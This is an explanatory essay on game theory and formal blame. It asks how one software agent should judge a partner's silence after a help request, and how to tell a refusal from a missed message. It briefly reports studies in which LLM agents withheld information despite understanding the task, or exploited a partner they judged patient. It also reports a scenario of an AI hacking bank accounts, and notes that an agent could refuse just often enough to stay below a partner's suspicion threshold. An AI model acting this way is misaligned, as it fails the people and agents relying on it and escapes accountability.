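# How AI agents should assign blame when others may not have seen a request for help

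## The problem: silence can mean refusal or a missed request

When one software agent asks another for help and gets no reply, it has to work out why and decide how to treat the other agent in future. Suppose two agents look after a company's software. At midnight, agent A finds that a test job keeps failing in code that agent B maintains, and sends B a message asking it to check. B neither replies nor fixes the code, so A spends three hours on the repair itself. The next afternoon, B sends A a request of its own. A has the same evidence whether B ignored the message or never received it. If B read the message and carried on with other work, A has a reason to withhold help, since an agent that can ignore requests without consequence will probably keep doing so. But if the message never reached B, withholding help penalises an agent that did nothing wrong, and may start a quarrel that B cannot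 understand.

A asked B for help and received neither help nor an answer. This silence may mean that B saw the request and decided not to help (a refusal), or that B never saw it (a missed request).

Experiments with language-model agents have produced both kinds of silence. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran groups of agents more than 29,000 times and deliberately disrupted the messages between them in most runs. When they removed a request on its way to a worker agent, the worker never learned of the task and produced nothing for the agents further along. On three of the five sets of tasks, no matched run recovered from that loss. The researchers also disturbed the underlying network and recorded what the agents could observe. A timeout, meaning that an expected message missed its deadline, could come from lost data, irregular delays, a temporary split in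 the network, or a reset or stalled connection. An agent that encounters a timeout therefore knows that something went wrong but very little about the cause. Because the researchers injected the faults themselves, their figures cannot be used to estimate how often requests go missing in ordinary use.

Messages that do arrive can also go unanswered. In *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark in which two coding agents each add a feature to the same code base, the messaging tool placed every message in the recipient's next prompt, yet direct questions still went unanswered. In one run, an agent asked its partner which approach it preferred and got no reply, and both kept working from assumptions that might not fit together. Silence after a delivered message is about as close to a refusal as a message log can show, but a message can be in a model's prompt without affecting what the model does next.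 The five models tested date from 2025, so newer ones may answer more reliably.

### The helping game

Biologists and economists study the choice to help with a very small model. In the helping game, which most papers call the donation game, each agent can help the other at a cost c to itself, and the help is worth b to the one that receives it, with b greater than c. Take b = 3 and c = 1, and let both agents need something in every round. If both requests get through, the payoffs are these, with A's first:

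| | B helps | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A refuses** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by refusing, because it saves the cost of helping. The same holds for B. If both agents follow this reasoning, they get 0 each, when helping each other would have given them 2 each. This conflict between individual and joint interest makes the game a social dilemma. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) gives the general payoffs: b − c for mutual help, b for refusing a helper, −c for helping a refuser and 0 for mutual refusal. Whenever b > c > 0, these payoffs have the same order as in a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of this conflict.

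When agents interact repeatedly, one that refuses today may be refused tomorrow, and that loss can outweigh what it saved by refusing. Whether it does depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with the same payoff now. A low δ can represent impatience or a real chance that the two agents never deal with each other again. Steady mutual help is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ). Refusing once brings 3, and then nothing if the other agent never helps again. Helping is therefore at least as good when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/3. For any b and c, the condition is δ ≥ c/b.

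Language-model agents can reason this way explicitly. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.1 with a discount factor of 0.99 compared an immediate gain of 1 from refusing with a drop from 5 to 0 in the payoff it could expect per round later, and chose to help. Players changed partners every round, so the later losses came through a bad reputation. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) points out that a long enough game has many equilibria and that cooperation in evolving populations is never fully stable.

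The condition δ ≥ c/b also takes for granted that each agent sees exactly what the other did.

### Three errors, and what each side knows afterwards

An execution error happens when an agent intends to help but fails. B might start on the failing job and run out of computing budget halfway. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) assumes that intended help sometimes fails, for instance for lack of resources, but that refusals always go as planned. An agent normally knows when it has failed.

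In a perception error, one agent acts as intended but the other misreads the action. For example, B fixes the job, but A's records wrongly show that B did nothing. *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (Mamiya and Ichinose, 2019) models this as a repeated game in which neither player sees the other's action. Each player privately receives a good or bad signal about that action, and the signal is sometimes wrong. Because A's signal is private, B cannot know that A has recorded B as refusing.

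A missed request differs from both because B makes no choice at all. In the usual models of error, every player knows in every round that it has a decision to make, and noise affects what happens to that decision afterwards. *Trading Favors*, by Hauser and Hopenhayn, comes closer. In its game, chances to do a favour arise at random, and only the player who gets one knows about it. A partner who receives no favour cannot tell whether the other player passed up a chance or never had one. But the potential helper in that game still knows whether it could have helped, whereas an agent that missed a request does not know that anyone wanted help.

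| What happened | What B knows | What A knows |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | It saw the request and chose not to help | It asked, and no help came |
| Execution error | It saw the request, tried and failed | It asked, and no help came |
| Perception error | It helped | It asked, and wrongly believes that no help came |
| Missed request | Nothing about the request | It asked, and no help came |

Silence is hard to read because A's column hardly changes from row to row. B's column determines how B will take A's next move. *Algorithmic Bounded Rationality, Optimality And Noise* (Ioannou and Nompelis, 2009) illustrates this with a contrite version of tit for tat, the strategy that copies the other player's last move. If a contrite player fails to help by accident, it accepts the other player's retaliation and goes back to cooperating, which ends the conflict. If it mistakes the other player's help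 for a refusal, it retaliates, believes it is justified, and does not accept being punished for it.

If B missed the request, it is in an equally bad position to make amends because it has no record of failing A. When A withholds help the next day, B sees an unprovoked refusal and has its own grounds for retaliating. A remembers asking, so it sees a partner that ignored it once and has now turned hostile.

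People also mistake missed messages for deliberate silence. Cramton (2001), in *The Mutual Knowledge Problem*, followed 13 student teams whose members worked together from different universities, mostly by e-mail. Because of a mistake in his mailing list, one member, Paul, sent six messages to "the whole team" that never went to his teammate Don. When Don proposed an online meeting place without mentioning the one Paul had already suggested, Paul attributed this to resentment. To Don, it looked as though Paul did no work. Paul eventually found and corrected the mistake, but still wrote afterwards that Don had deliberately ignored him. All 13 teams had some trouble interpreting silence, and six had serious trouble. At various times, silence had meant agreement, strong disagreement, absence, technical trouble, or that the person had not noticed the question. The study looked at students at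 the turn of the century, not software, but any agent that keeps a record of its own requests and can't see the other side's inbox can make the same mistake.

### Blame, punishment and credit

In deciding how to treat B, A has to decide both whether to blame B and whether to punish B, and these questions are easy to confuse. Blaming B means judging that B is at fault for the job staying broken. Punishment is an action that lowers B's payoff in response to what B seems to have done, which in the helping game usually means withholding help.

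Philosophers disagree about whether blame is only a judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes theories that say it is as cognitive, and distinguishes them from theories based on emotions, desires, or the function that blame serves. The cognitive view suits software agents best, because designers can specify a judgement and the evidence it needs without settling whether the agent resents anything. Fault also requires more than a causal link. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* distinguishes responsibility, which means that someone can reasonably be expected to answer for an act, from culpability, which means being in the wrong. B may have to answer for code it maintains without being culpable for not answering a request it never saw.

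A's judgement of B need not determine how A treats B. A can conclude that B refused and help it anyway, because keeping a useful partner matters more than one lost evening. A can also follow a rule of withholding help after every silence, as a deterrent, without judging whether B was at fault. This rule may work, but it will also penalize agents that did nothing wrong. Whether that is acceptable is a separate question from whether those agents are to blame.

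Credit is the favourable counterpart of blame, a judgement that an agent deserves recognition for a good outcome. The evidence for credit is usually much better than the evidence for blame. If B fixes the job after A asks, B almost certainly saw the request and chose to help, though B might have fixed the job that night anyway. If B stays silent, A can't tell from the silence whether B refused the request or missed it. A can therefore give credit after a single event, but to assign blame it also needs a record of B's past behaviour and an estimate of how often requests go unseen, which it can combine using Bayesian inference.

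### Private, shared and common knowledge of a need

What each agent knows about the other's knowledge also matters. In *Common knowledge that help is needed increases helping behavior in children*, Siposova, Grueneisen and colleagues give the example of a young man sitting on a crowded bus when an elderly woman with a cane gets on. Until he notices her, her need for a seat is private knowledge, because only she knows about it. If he sees her reflection in the window, the knowledge is shared, since both of them know that she needs a seat, but she cannot tell that he knows. Once their eyes meet, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that each knows, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. If he has seen only her reflection, he can stay seated and claim that he never saw her, but he can't use that excuse after they make eye contact.

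The researchers tested whether the excuse changes behaviour. They had 100 six-year-olds collect stickers from a box that would lock for good if the child walked away. An experimenter with a crutch and an arm in a sling then said aloud, to nobody in particular, that she could not move a carton off her chair. Every child wore headphones that played no sound, so they could all hear her. Half the children knew that she knew this, and 48 percent of that group gave up the stickers to help. The other half knew that she believed they could not hear, and only 28 percent helped. The researchers note that, without a neutral condition for comparison, they cannot tell whether common knowledge increased helping or the excuse reduced it.

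For A and B, the levels of knowledge correspond to the possible causes of silence. If B missed the request, only A knows about the need. If B saw the message and said nothing, both know about it, but like the man looking at the window, B can refuse without A being able to prove it. Any reply, even a bare acknowledgement, removes that deniability because it shows that B saw the request. Whether software agents exploit such deniability, as some of the children may have done, is an empirical question, but a policy of excusing every silence would reward any agent that learned to.

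### The two mistakes

Let the seeing probability s be the chance that an agent sees a request sent to it, and set s = 0.9. Like b = 3 and c = 1, this value is chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and is not a measurement. Assume also that requests are missed at random, independently of whether the other agent wants to help.

A can then mistakenly punish an agent that never saw the request or excuse one that refused.

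The harshest policy is to stop helping for good after one silence. Even a partner that helps every time it sees a request will be silent one time in ten, and the chance that it responds to all of ten requests is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. If both agents follow the policy, their cooperation ends in the fifth or sixth round on average, even though neither refused a request before the policy required it.

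Excusing every silence avoids that. Two willing agents that do so each earn 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 1.8 per round, compared with 2 if every request got through, so missed requests alone do little damage. But an unwilling agent can exploit this policy. If it never helps and its partner always excuses it, it earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 per round, 50% more than it would by cooperating, while its partner loses 0.9 per round.

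Any rule for punishing a single silence gives an agent that refused and an agent that missed the request the same chance of punishment. A longer record helps A identify an agent that always refuses, since that agent is silent every time and a willing one only 10 percent of the time. It helps much less against an agent that refuses just 5 percent of the requests it sees. That agent is silent 14.5 percent of the time instead of 10, and A would need nearly 200 requests for the difference to reach two standard errors.

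## Working out whether the request was seen

Besides the seeing probability s, A needs an estimate of the refusal rate r, the chance that B turns down a request it has seen. B is silent either because it saw the request and refused, which has probability s × r, or because it missed the request, which has probability 1 − s. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a silence was a refusal is the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

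P(refusal | silence) = sr / (sr + 1 − s)

With s = 0.9 and r = 0.02, this is 0.018/0.118, or about 15 percent. An agent that treated every such silence as a refusal would be wrong about 85 percent of the time.

The result depends heavily on r, and 2 percent may be too low for some language-model agents. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) measured how well models follow instructions to cooperate when helping doesn't disadvantage them. The researchers automated first the requests and then the responses to separate unwillingness from lack of skill. They found that several highly capable models withheld information even though they understood the objective. If r were 20 percent, a silence would have a 64 percent chance of being a refusal.

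A can't fix this by counting silences. The overall silence rate is 1 − s(1 − r), and very different pairs of s and r can give the same rate. An agent that sees 90 percent of requests and refuses 2 percent of those is silent 11.8 percent of the time, and so is one that sees 98 percent and refuses 10 percent of those. Refusals make up 15 percent of the first agent's silences and 83 percent of the second's. A needs separate evidence about the channel to tell these two agents apart, however long its record of silences is.

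### What silence shows about B's character

A may also be unsure what kind of agent B is. Suppose that 10 percent of agents refuse every request, and that the other 90 percent are ordinary agents with r = 0.02. A constant refuser is silent every time, and an ordinary agent is silent with probability 0.118. After one silence, the chance that B is a constant refuser rises from 10 percent to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.118) ≈ 48.5 percent.

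If a second request also gets no reply, and the two failures are independent, 0.118 is squared and the chance rises to about 89 percent.

The chance that B refused the latest request is lower than the chance that B is a constant refuser, because even a constant refuser fails to see one request in ten. After two silences, the chance that B refused the latest request is about 82 percent. How A should treat B tomorrow depends mostly on B's character, but a formal blame score for tonight's silence requires the probability that B saw tonight's request.

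### When one fault causes several silences

The 89 percent figure depends on the two failures being independent, and communication failures often aren't. If B's inbox stopped working at midnight, B received none of the messages A sent afterwards. Suppose the channel is either up for both requests or down for both, and is down with probability 0.1. An ordinary agent is then silent twice with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02² ≈ 0.1004, which is only slightly less than the probability of one silence. The chance that B is a constant refuser is then about 53 percent.

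More silences through the same channel add almost no evidence. After a hundred unanswered messages the figure is still 53 percent, because a broken channel would explain a hundred silences as well as two. Treating the silences as independent can cause a large error. In one of Cramton's student teams, a single mistake in Paul's mailing list kept six messages from reaching Don. An agent in Paul's position that treated the six misses as independent, with a 10 percent chance of each, would have put the chance of all six at one in a million and been more than 99.99 percent sure that its partner always refused.

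A repeated request is informative only to the extent that it could have got through when the first one didn't. If a failed channel has an even chance of working again by the time A sends the second request, then after two unanswered requests there is about a 68 percent chance that the recipient always refuses. A learns very little from three messages sent in the same minute, but more from one sent the next day or by another route.

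### Evidence about the channel

The best evidence is often something other than a further request for help. The table shows how to interpret a single silence under three estimates of s, again chosen for illustration.

| What A finds out | s | Chance that an ordinary partner refused | Chance that B is a constant refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other agents also got no answer from B that night | 0.5 | 2% | 18% |
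| Nothing further | 0.9 | 15% | 48.5% |
| B answered another message that A sent by the same route at the same time | 0.99 | 66% | 79% |

The last row assumes that constant refusers answer unrelated messages as readily as anyone else.

Activity logs can settle more, if A has access to them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted failures using traces, step-by-step records of what each agent received and produced. Of the 456 traces with communication failures, 186 involved an agent that contributed little or nothing, a category that includes blank outputs and abstentions. In another 29, one part of the system held relevant information but did not pass it on clearly. These failures could look the same to an agent waiting for an answer. If B's log shows the request in its prompt followed by a blank output, the request arrived, although *CooperBench* showed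 that delivery does not guarantee that a model notices a message.

Past response times help A decide when a delay has become a silence. Programs in distributed systems face this problem when they monitor one another through heartbeats, short messages that show a process is still running. Apache Pekko's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, part of a toolkit for such systems, computes a suspicion level

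phi = −log10(1 − F(t)),

where t is the time since the last heartbeat and F(t) is the share of past gaps that would have been shorter, according to a normal distribution fitted to them. A phi of 1 means that a working process would stay quiet this long one time in ten, and a phi of 2 means one time in a hundred. A could apply the same formula to B's replies. If these usually take ten minutes, with a standard deviation of five, phi is about 1.6 after twenty minutes and 2.9 after twenty-five. The detector reports a level and leaves its interpretation to the application, so A could send a reminder at a low level and look for another helper at a higher one. Heartbeats themselves are weaker evidence, since they show that B is running and not that it has read its messages.

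Agents that ignore delay can judge a partner's character too harshly or too favorably. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026), one agent in a trial with a five-second delay noticed that its partner had not retaliated, took this as "patience", and chose to exploit the partner again.

### How sure A should be before it withholds help

Suppose B now asks A for help, and A believes with probability x that B is a constant refuser. A can make two mistakes. Helping a constant refuser wastes an amount H, and withholding help from an ordinary partner loses an amount W. Withholding has the lower expected cost when xH > (1 − x)W, which means

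x > W / (W + H).

In the helping game with b = 3 and c = 1, H is 1, and W depends on how an ordinary partner reacts. If an ordinary partner would respond by withholding help once, A saves 1 now and gives up help worth about 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so W is 1.7 and the threshold is 63 percent. A's belief is 48.5 percent after one silence and 53 percent after two silences that share a cause, so in both cases it should go on helping. After two independent silences its belief is 89 percent, and it should stop. If withholding would instead set off retaliation that loses A ten rounds of cooperation worth 1.8 each, W is 18 and the threshold rises to 95 percent. A should then wait for a third independent silence, which brings its belief to about 98.5 percent.

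All this treats B's character as fixed. If B knew A's threshold, it could refuse occasionally while keeping A's suspicion just below that threshold. Preventing this requires A's rule for updating beliefs to be part of an equilibrium, in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

### Belief-based packet forwarding

Engineers worked out such a rule for wireless networks in which devices relay data packets for one another without any central equipment. Relaying uses a device's own resources, so a selfish device has an incentive to drop other devices' packets. But a device that does forward a packet can still lose it to a broken link, and Hoang, Lu and colleagues (2015) point out in *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* that other devices may then misjudge it as selfish. Ji (2007) set out a method for this case in *Game Theoretical Framework for Cooperation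 in Autonomous Wireless Networks*, and Ji, Yu and Liu (2010) published it as *A Belief Evaluation Framework in Autonomous MANETs under Noisy and Imperfect Observation*.

Two nodes need each other as relays in every round. Forwarding a packet corresponds to helping, and dropping it corresponds to refusing. Let c be the cost of forwarding a packet, and let b be the average benefit of having one forwarded, after allowing for lost packets. Each node privately receives a signal about what the other did. With probability λ, a forwarded packet produces a drop signal because the link failed. With probability ε, a dropped packet produces a forwarding signal, for instance because the relay deceived the monitoring system. Unlike an agent that missed a request, a relay knows that its partner wanted help, but the sender must still make the same inference as A.

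Each node follows one of two plans. Under the conditional plan, it forwards now and continues until its first drop signal, after which it drops everything. Under the other plan it always drops. Let μ be a node's belief that its partner is currently on the conditional plan. If the node forwarded and received a forwarding signal, its new belief is

μ(1 − λ)² / [μ(1 − λ) + (1 − μ)ε].

If it forwarded and received a drop signal, its new belief is

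μλ(1 − λ) / [μλ + (1 − μ)(1 − ε)].

Each denominator is the total probability of the signal. Each numerator has an extra factor of 1 − λ because a cooperative partner keeps cooperating only if it also received a forwarding signal. Each node therefore has to allow for the possibility that its own help went undetected.

The node then compares the two plans. Take b = 3, c = 1, λ = 0.1, ε = 0.02 and a discount factor δ of 0.5. Against a partner on the conditional plan, the conditional plan earns an average of 1.76 per round and always dropping earns 1.52, so forwarding gains 0.24. Against a partner that always drops, forwarding loses 0.51. The node should forward if its belief is above 0.51/(0.51 + 0.24), or about 0.68. This is the earlier calculation of the two mistakes, with the belief measured as trust instead of suspicion. In general the threshold is

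c/(b − c) × [1 − δ(1 − λ)²] / [δ(1 − λ − ε)].

In the algorithm, a node starts with its belief equal to the threshold. In the equilibrium, it also forwards its first packet with that probability, so its partner's starting belief is correct. After every round, the node updates its belief, then forwards the next packet if the belief is above the threshold and drops it if the belief is below. It stores only its belief, its last action and its last signal.

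In the example, one forwarding signal raises the belief from 0.68 to about 0.89. Further forwarding signals can't raise it above 0.90, because there is always a 10 percent chance that the partner has just received a false drop signal. One drop signal lowers the belief from 0.89 to 0.41, which is below the threshold, so the node stops forwarding. Its partner soon detects this and stops too, so a single lost packet can end their cooperation. A long record of forwarding doesn't prevent this, because the belief is about the partner's current plan, which may have changed one round ago. Cooperation therefore lasts no longer than under the policy of stopping for good after one silence.

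Ji proved that these strategies form a sequential equilibrium, meaning that each node's beliefs follow from Bayes' rule and, given those beliefs, no node can gain by acting differently at any point. The proof requires the threshold to lie between one half and the highest belief that good signals can sustain, which is 0.90 here. With these numbers, the discount factor must be between about 0.42 and 0.59. Nodes that expect to deal with each other for a long time have discount factors close to 1, so the result doesn't cover them directly.

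Interleaving solves this problem and also limits the damage from lost packets. The nodes split their play into N separate games, or threads, and keep a separate belief for each one. The first thread covers rounds 1, N + 1, 2N + 1 and so on, and the second covers rounds 2, N + 2, 2N + 2 and so on. Consecutive turns in a thread are N rounds apart, so its effective discount factor is δ to the power N. With δ = 0.99 and 69 threads, this is about 0.5, as in the worked example. A lost packet ends cooperation in only one of the 69 threads.

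The choice of N has a large effect on the payoff. With 69 threads, the expected payoff is about 1.02 per round, roughly half of the 2 that unconditional forwarding would bring. With 86 threads, the effective discount factor falls to 0.42 and the threshold rises to 0.89. The nodes then begin more of their threads by forwarding, which raises the payoff to about 1.56, close to Ji's upper bound of 1.58 for these error rates.

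In Ji's simulations of 100 nodes, with a benefit of 1, a cost of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.999, nodes using the method earned about 80 percent of the payoff from unconditional forwarding when links failed 10 percent of the time. Nodes that sometimes dropped packets when the method required forwarding earned less than those that followed it. For routes with several relays, Ji treated the sender's dealings with each relay as a separate two-player game and had the sender choose the route with the highest product of beliefs. With λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, nodes using this approach earned more than 70 percent of the cooperative payoff.

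Interleaving delays the loss of cooperation but does not repair it. Each thread still fails eventually, typically within about 360 rounds when there are 69 threads. The payoffs stay high because a discount factor of 0.99 gives very little weight to rounds that far ahead. Keeping the threads separate also means that A ignores evidence from other threads, so if B always refused, A would have to discover this separately in all 69.

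### Waiting for a pattern

In *Accident or Intention*, Au and Nau (2006) designed a strategy that gives a good record much more weight. It plays a prisoner's dilemma in which noise sometimes turns a cooperative move into a defection, the equivalent of a refusal, or the reverse. The strategy describes its partner's behaviour with four rules, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Once the partner has reacted to a situation the same way several times in a row, the strategy treats that reaction as a fixed rule. If the partner later breaks the rule, the strategy counts the violation but keeps playing as if nothing had changed. One move that fits the rule resets the count to zero. In the best version, the strategy concludes that the partner's behaviour has changed, and starts learning again, only when the count rises above four.

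It has to wait this long because accidents cluster by chance. Au and Nau calculated that with 10 percent noise, a game of 200 rounds has an 84 percent chance of containing two accidents in a row and a 16 percent chance of containing three in a row. A strategy that only averages recent behaviour could mistake such a cluster for a change of policy.

Au and Nau entered nine versions of their program in a 2005 tournament with 165 programs and 10 percent noise. Seven finished in the top ten. The best came third, behind two programs whose scores were raised by teams of helper programs that gave up their own points. Tit for tat came 33rd. Against opponents outside such teams, Au and Nau's best version reached mutual cooperation in 54 percent of rounds and tit for tat in 33 percent. A more forgiving strategy, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, reached 55 percent, but opponents exploited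 it in 20 percent of rounds, compared with 15 percent for Au and Nau's version. *Symbolic noise detection in the noisy iterated chicken game* (Au, Kraus and Nau, 2007) later turned the method into a component that can be added to any strategy.

Au and Nau described a way to cheat their own method. A "hypocrite" that usually plays tit for tat but occasionally defects will look like a cooperative partner with bad luck. The agent from the previous section that refuses 5 percent of the requests it sees would escape blame in the same way. Correlated failures can instead lead an agent to blame a willing partner. If each request has an independent 10 percent chance of being missed, the chance of missing five in a row is one in 100,000, but an outage that lasts for five requests will also cross the threshold.

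### Inferring motives

An agent can also infer what its partner wants. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes the Bayesian Reciprocator, an agent that values its partner's payoff in proportion to the probability it assigns to the partner being a reciprocator too. If that probability is μ, helping in the helping game is worth μb − c to the agent, so it helps when μ > c/b. For b = 3 and c = 1, this threshold is one third.

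The Reciprocator starts with a belief of 0.5 that its partner is also a Reciprocator, and divides the rest among other types, such as selfish agents and altruists that always help. Suppose there are only these three types and 10 percent of actions go wrong. If the partner fails to help in the first round, the belief falls to about 0.17 and the Reciprocator stops helping. If the same failure comes after three rounds of help, the belief is still about 0.66 and the Reciprocator keeps helping. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this to the weight that people give to first impressions. A missed request therefore does the most harm at the start of a relationship.

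The Reciprocator can also recognise justified refusals. If B withholds help just after A did, B may be a reciprocator that now distrusts A, so A's opinion of B falls less than it would after an unprovoked refusal. To make this inference, A needs to know what B believes about A. A works this out from the events both have observed, assuming that each knows the other observed them too.

In simulations where successful types spread through a population and pairs played nine rounds together, the Reciprocator outcompeted selfish agents when the rate of accidental actions was below 0.3. Tit for tat and other simple cooperative strategies broke down above 0.1 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Observation errors were far more damaging, because they leave agents with different records that they believe are the same. In a setting where every agent watched every interaction but no pair met twice, selfish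 agents took over once the observation error rate reached 0.075. A missed request creates the same kind of mismatch, since A's record contains a request that B's does not. The results for accidental actions are therefore a poor guide to how well the model would handle missed requests.

Inference can also fail when both partners use it. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) gives agents a model in which a partner's intention is hidden and its action sometimes doesn't match that intention. After seeing one defection, such an agent infers an accident only if it was already more than 1 − e sure that its partner meant to cooperate, where e is the error rate. With a 10 percent error rate, it must have been more than 90 percent sure. Agents that plan further ahead weigh several rounds together and can forgive more.

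Against tit for tat, these agents did better than similar ones that took every action at face value, except at the highest noise level, where both did about equally well. When two of them played each other, cooperation was strong at 5 percent noise but collapsed between 10 and 15 percent, while cooperation between the simpler agents declined only gradually. The agents could still recognise accidents at 15 percent noise, where a cooperative partner had a 97 percent chance of producing a pattern they would forgive. But when an accident did provoke retaliation, the retaliating agent really was hostile. Its partner correctly inferred this and retaliated too, and each agent's retaliation then confirmed the other's expectation of hostility.

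## Defining blame when agents know different things

A can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that B refused. How much B is to blame, whether or not it refused, depends on how A defines blame. To compare definitions, suppose there are two more agents, a relay and C. A sends its request to the relay, which should pass it on to both B and C. Either B or C could repair the job alone, but the relay drops the request and the job stays broken.

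### Degrees of responsibility

An act caused an outcome, by the simplest test, if the outcome would not have happened without it. That test fails when no single act was decisive. For example, if a candidate wins a vote 11–0, no single vote changed the result, even though the voters together elected the candidate. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* therefore measures how far an act was from being decisive. The degree of responsibility is 1/(n + 1), where n is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. In the 11–0 vote, five other voters must switch before one vote matters, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six voters in the majority has a degree of 1. An act that is not a cause has a degree of 0, and the degrees need not add up to 1. According to Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility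 for Formal Verification and Beyond*, the measure qualitatively captures how people allocate responsibility.

If B and C would both have helped, the relay has a degree of responsibility of 1, because passing the request on would have saved the job. B's degree depends on the model. If the model has a variable for what B would do on receiving a request, B is not a cause, because B would have helped and no other decision would have done better. But if the model only has a variable for whether B repaired the job, B's inaction has a degree of 1, because the job would have been fixed if B had happened to repair it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that the answer can depend on the model. There need not be one right model, and Halpern sees it as an advantage that disputes about cause become disputes about which model describes the world better. For A, the question is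 whether B could really have repaired a job that nobody had told it about.

Now suppose that B and C would both have refused. Passing the request on would have saved the job only if one helper had also agreed, and a helper's agreement would have mattered only if the relay had passed the request on. Each of the three agents therefore needs one other change, which gives each a degree of 1/2. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) object to this kind of result. Two pairs of agents could have saved the job, the relay with B and the relay with C. The relay belongs to both pairs, but its score doesn't reflect that.

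They use the Shapley value instead, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. It treats the three agents as switching to good behaviour one at a time, in random order, and assigns all the responsibility to the agent whose switch saves the job. The relay's switch saves the job in four of the six possible orders, and B's and C's in one each, so the relay's share is 2/3 and each helper's is 1/6.

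### Blame as expected responsibility

These scores do not depend on what the agents knew. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility over the situations it thought possible before it acted. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who is wrongly certain that his rifle holds blanks can have full responsibility and no blame.

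The definition gives very different scores for B's silence:

- B was the only possible helper, saw the request and refused. If B was sure its help would have worked, its blame is 1.
- B saw the request and refused, knowing that C had been asked too. With the earlier figures (s = 0.9 and r = 0.02), C stays silent 11.8 percent of the time. B's refusal only matters then, so its blame is 0.118.
- B never saw the request. Perhaps it thinks that on any given night there is a 2 percent chance that some job needs it and nobody else will step in. Even if the model allows B to go and repair such a job unasked, its blame is 0.02.

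By the same method, the relay's blame is 0.5 if it dropped the message to save bandwidth and thought there was a 50% chance that A had also written to the willing helpers directly.

A usually can't tell which of these cases it is facing, so it has to average a second time. If B was the only possible helper, there is a 15 percent chance that B's blame is 1 and an 85 percent chance that it is 0.02, which gives an expected blame of about 0.17. B's actual blame is still either 1 or 0.02, and the average reflects A's uncertainty about which.

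A weakness of this definition is that it relies on the agent's own beliefs. An agent that always assumes someone else will help is never much to blame for refusing, however often that assumption turns out wrong.

### Knowing how to prevent the outcome

*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) uses an all-or-nothing definition. An agent is to blame for an outcome if the outcome happened and the agent knew how to prevent it. The agent knew how if a single action would have prevented the outcome in every starting state that the agent could not tell apart from the real one. An action that would have worked in only some of those states is not enough.

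In their example, a self-driving truck with failed brakes approaches a junction. A car driver can avoid the truck either by speeding up or by slowing down, but which one works depends on the truck's speed, which she can't judge. She slows down, and they collide. She is not to blame, because she didn't know which action would avoid the crash. A self-driving car that received the truck's exact speed by radio and still slowed down would be to blame.

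This separates refusing a request from missing it. B knew what to do if it read the request and ignored it, but if the request never arrived, B could not tell that night from any other and did not know to make the repair that would have worked.

But under this definition, an agent is to blame only if it had an action that was certain to save the job. If B's repairs fail one time in a hundred, B had no such action, so it is not to blame even for a deliberate refusal. Taken literally, this would excuse almost every agent on an unreliable network. Chockler and Halpern's averages handle such cases better, because a 99 percent chance of success counts nearly as much as certainty.

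### Blame for failing to pass a warning on

The relay could not repair anything itself, but it may have known how B could. In *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2019) extend their definition to this case, so that one agent or group is to blame if it knew how another could have prevented the outcome.

Naumov and Tao take the idea from a legal case. In 1969, a student in California killed Tatiana Tarasoff, less than two months after telling a university psychiatrist that he intended to. In Naumov and Tao's model, her parents could have saved her by taking her away at the right time, but they did not know when that was. The university did, so it is to blame for not warning them. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect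 that person.

A relay is in the university's position if it reads the requests it handles, but not if it only moves encrypted data, because then it never knew what B could have done. The formal definition has a gap, though, because it depends only on who knew what at the start, not on whether they told anyone. A also knew how B could have saved the job, so A meets the definition too, even though A asked for help. To use this rule, a designer has to add the condition that the agent failed to send the warning.

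People, too, are willing to blame an agent several steps away from the harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, they rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked the AI to make money, the ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. Participants mainly blamed whoever had chosen the harmful method, and their ratings of who could foresee the outcome followed the same pattern. Both scenarios involve deliberate wrongdoing, so they are only indirect evidence about a relay that fails to act.

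### Responsibility gaps and diffusion

A definition can also leave nobody to blame, or several agents at once. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call an agent responsible if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. If something goes wrong and no agent meets this test, there is a responsibility gap. If more than one does, there is diffusion. (Diffusion here is a property of the decision procedure. The tendency of agents to do less when others could act is a matter of behaviour.)

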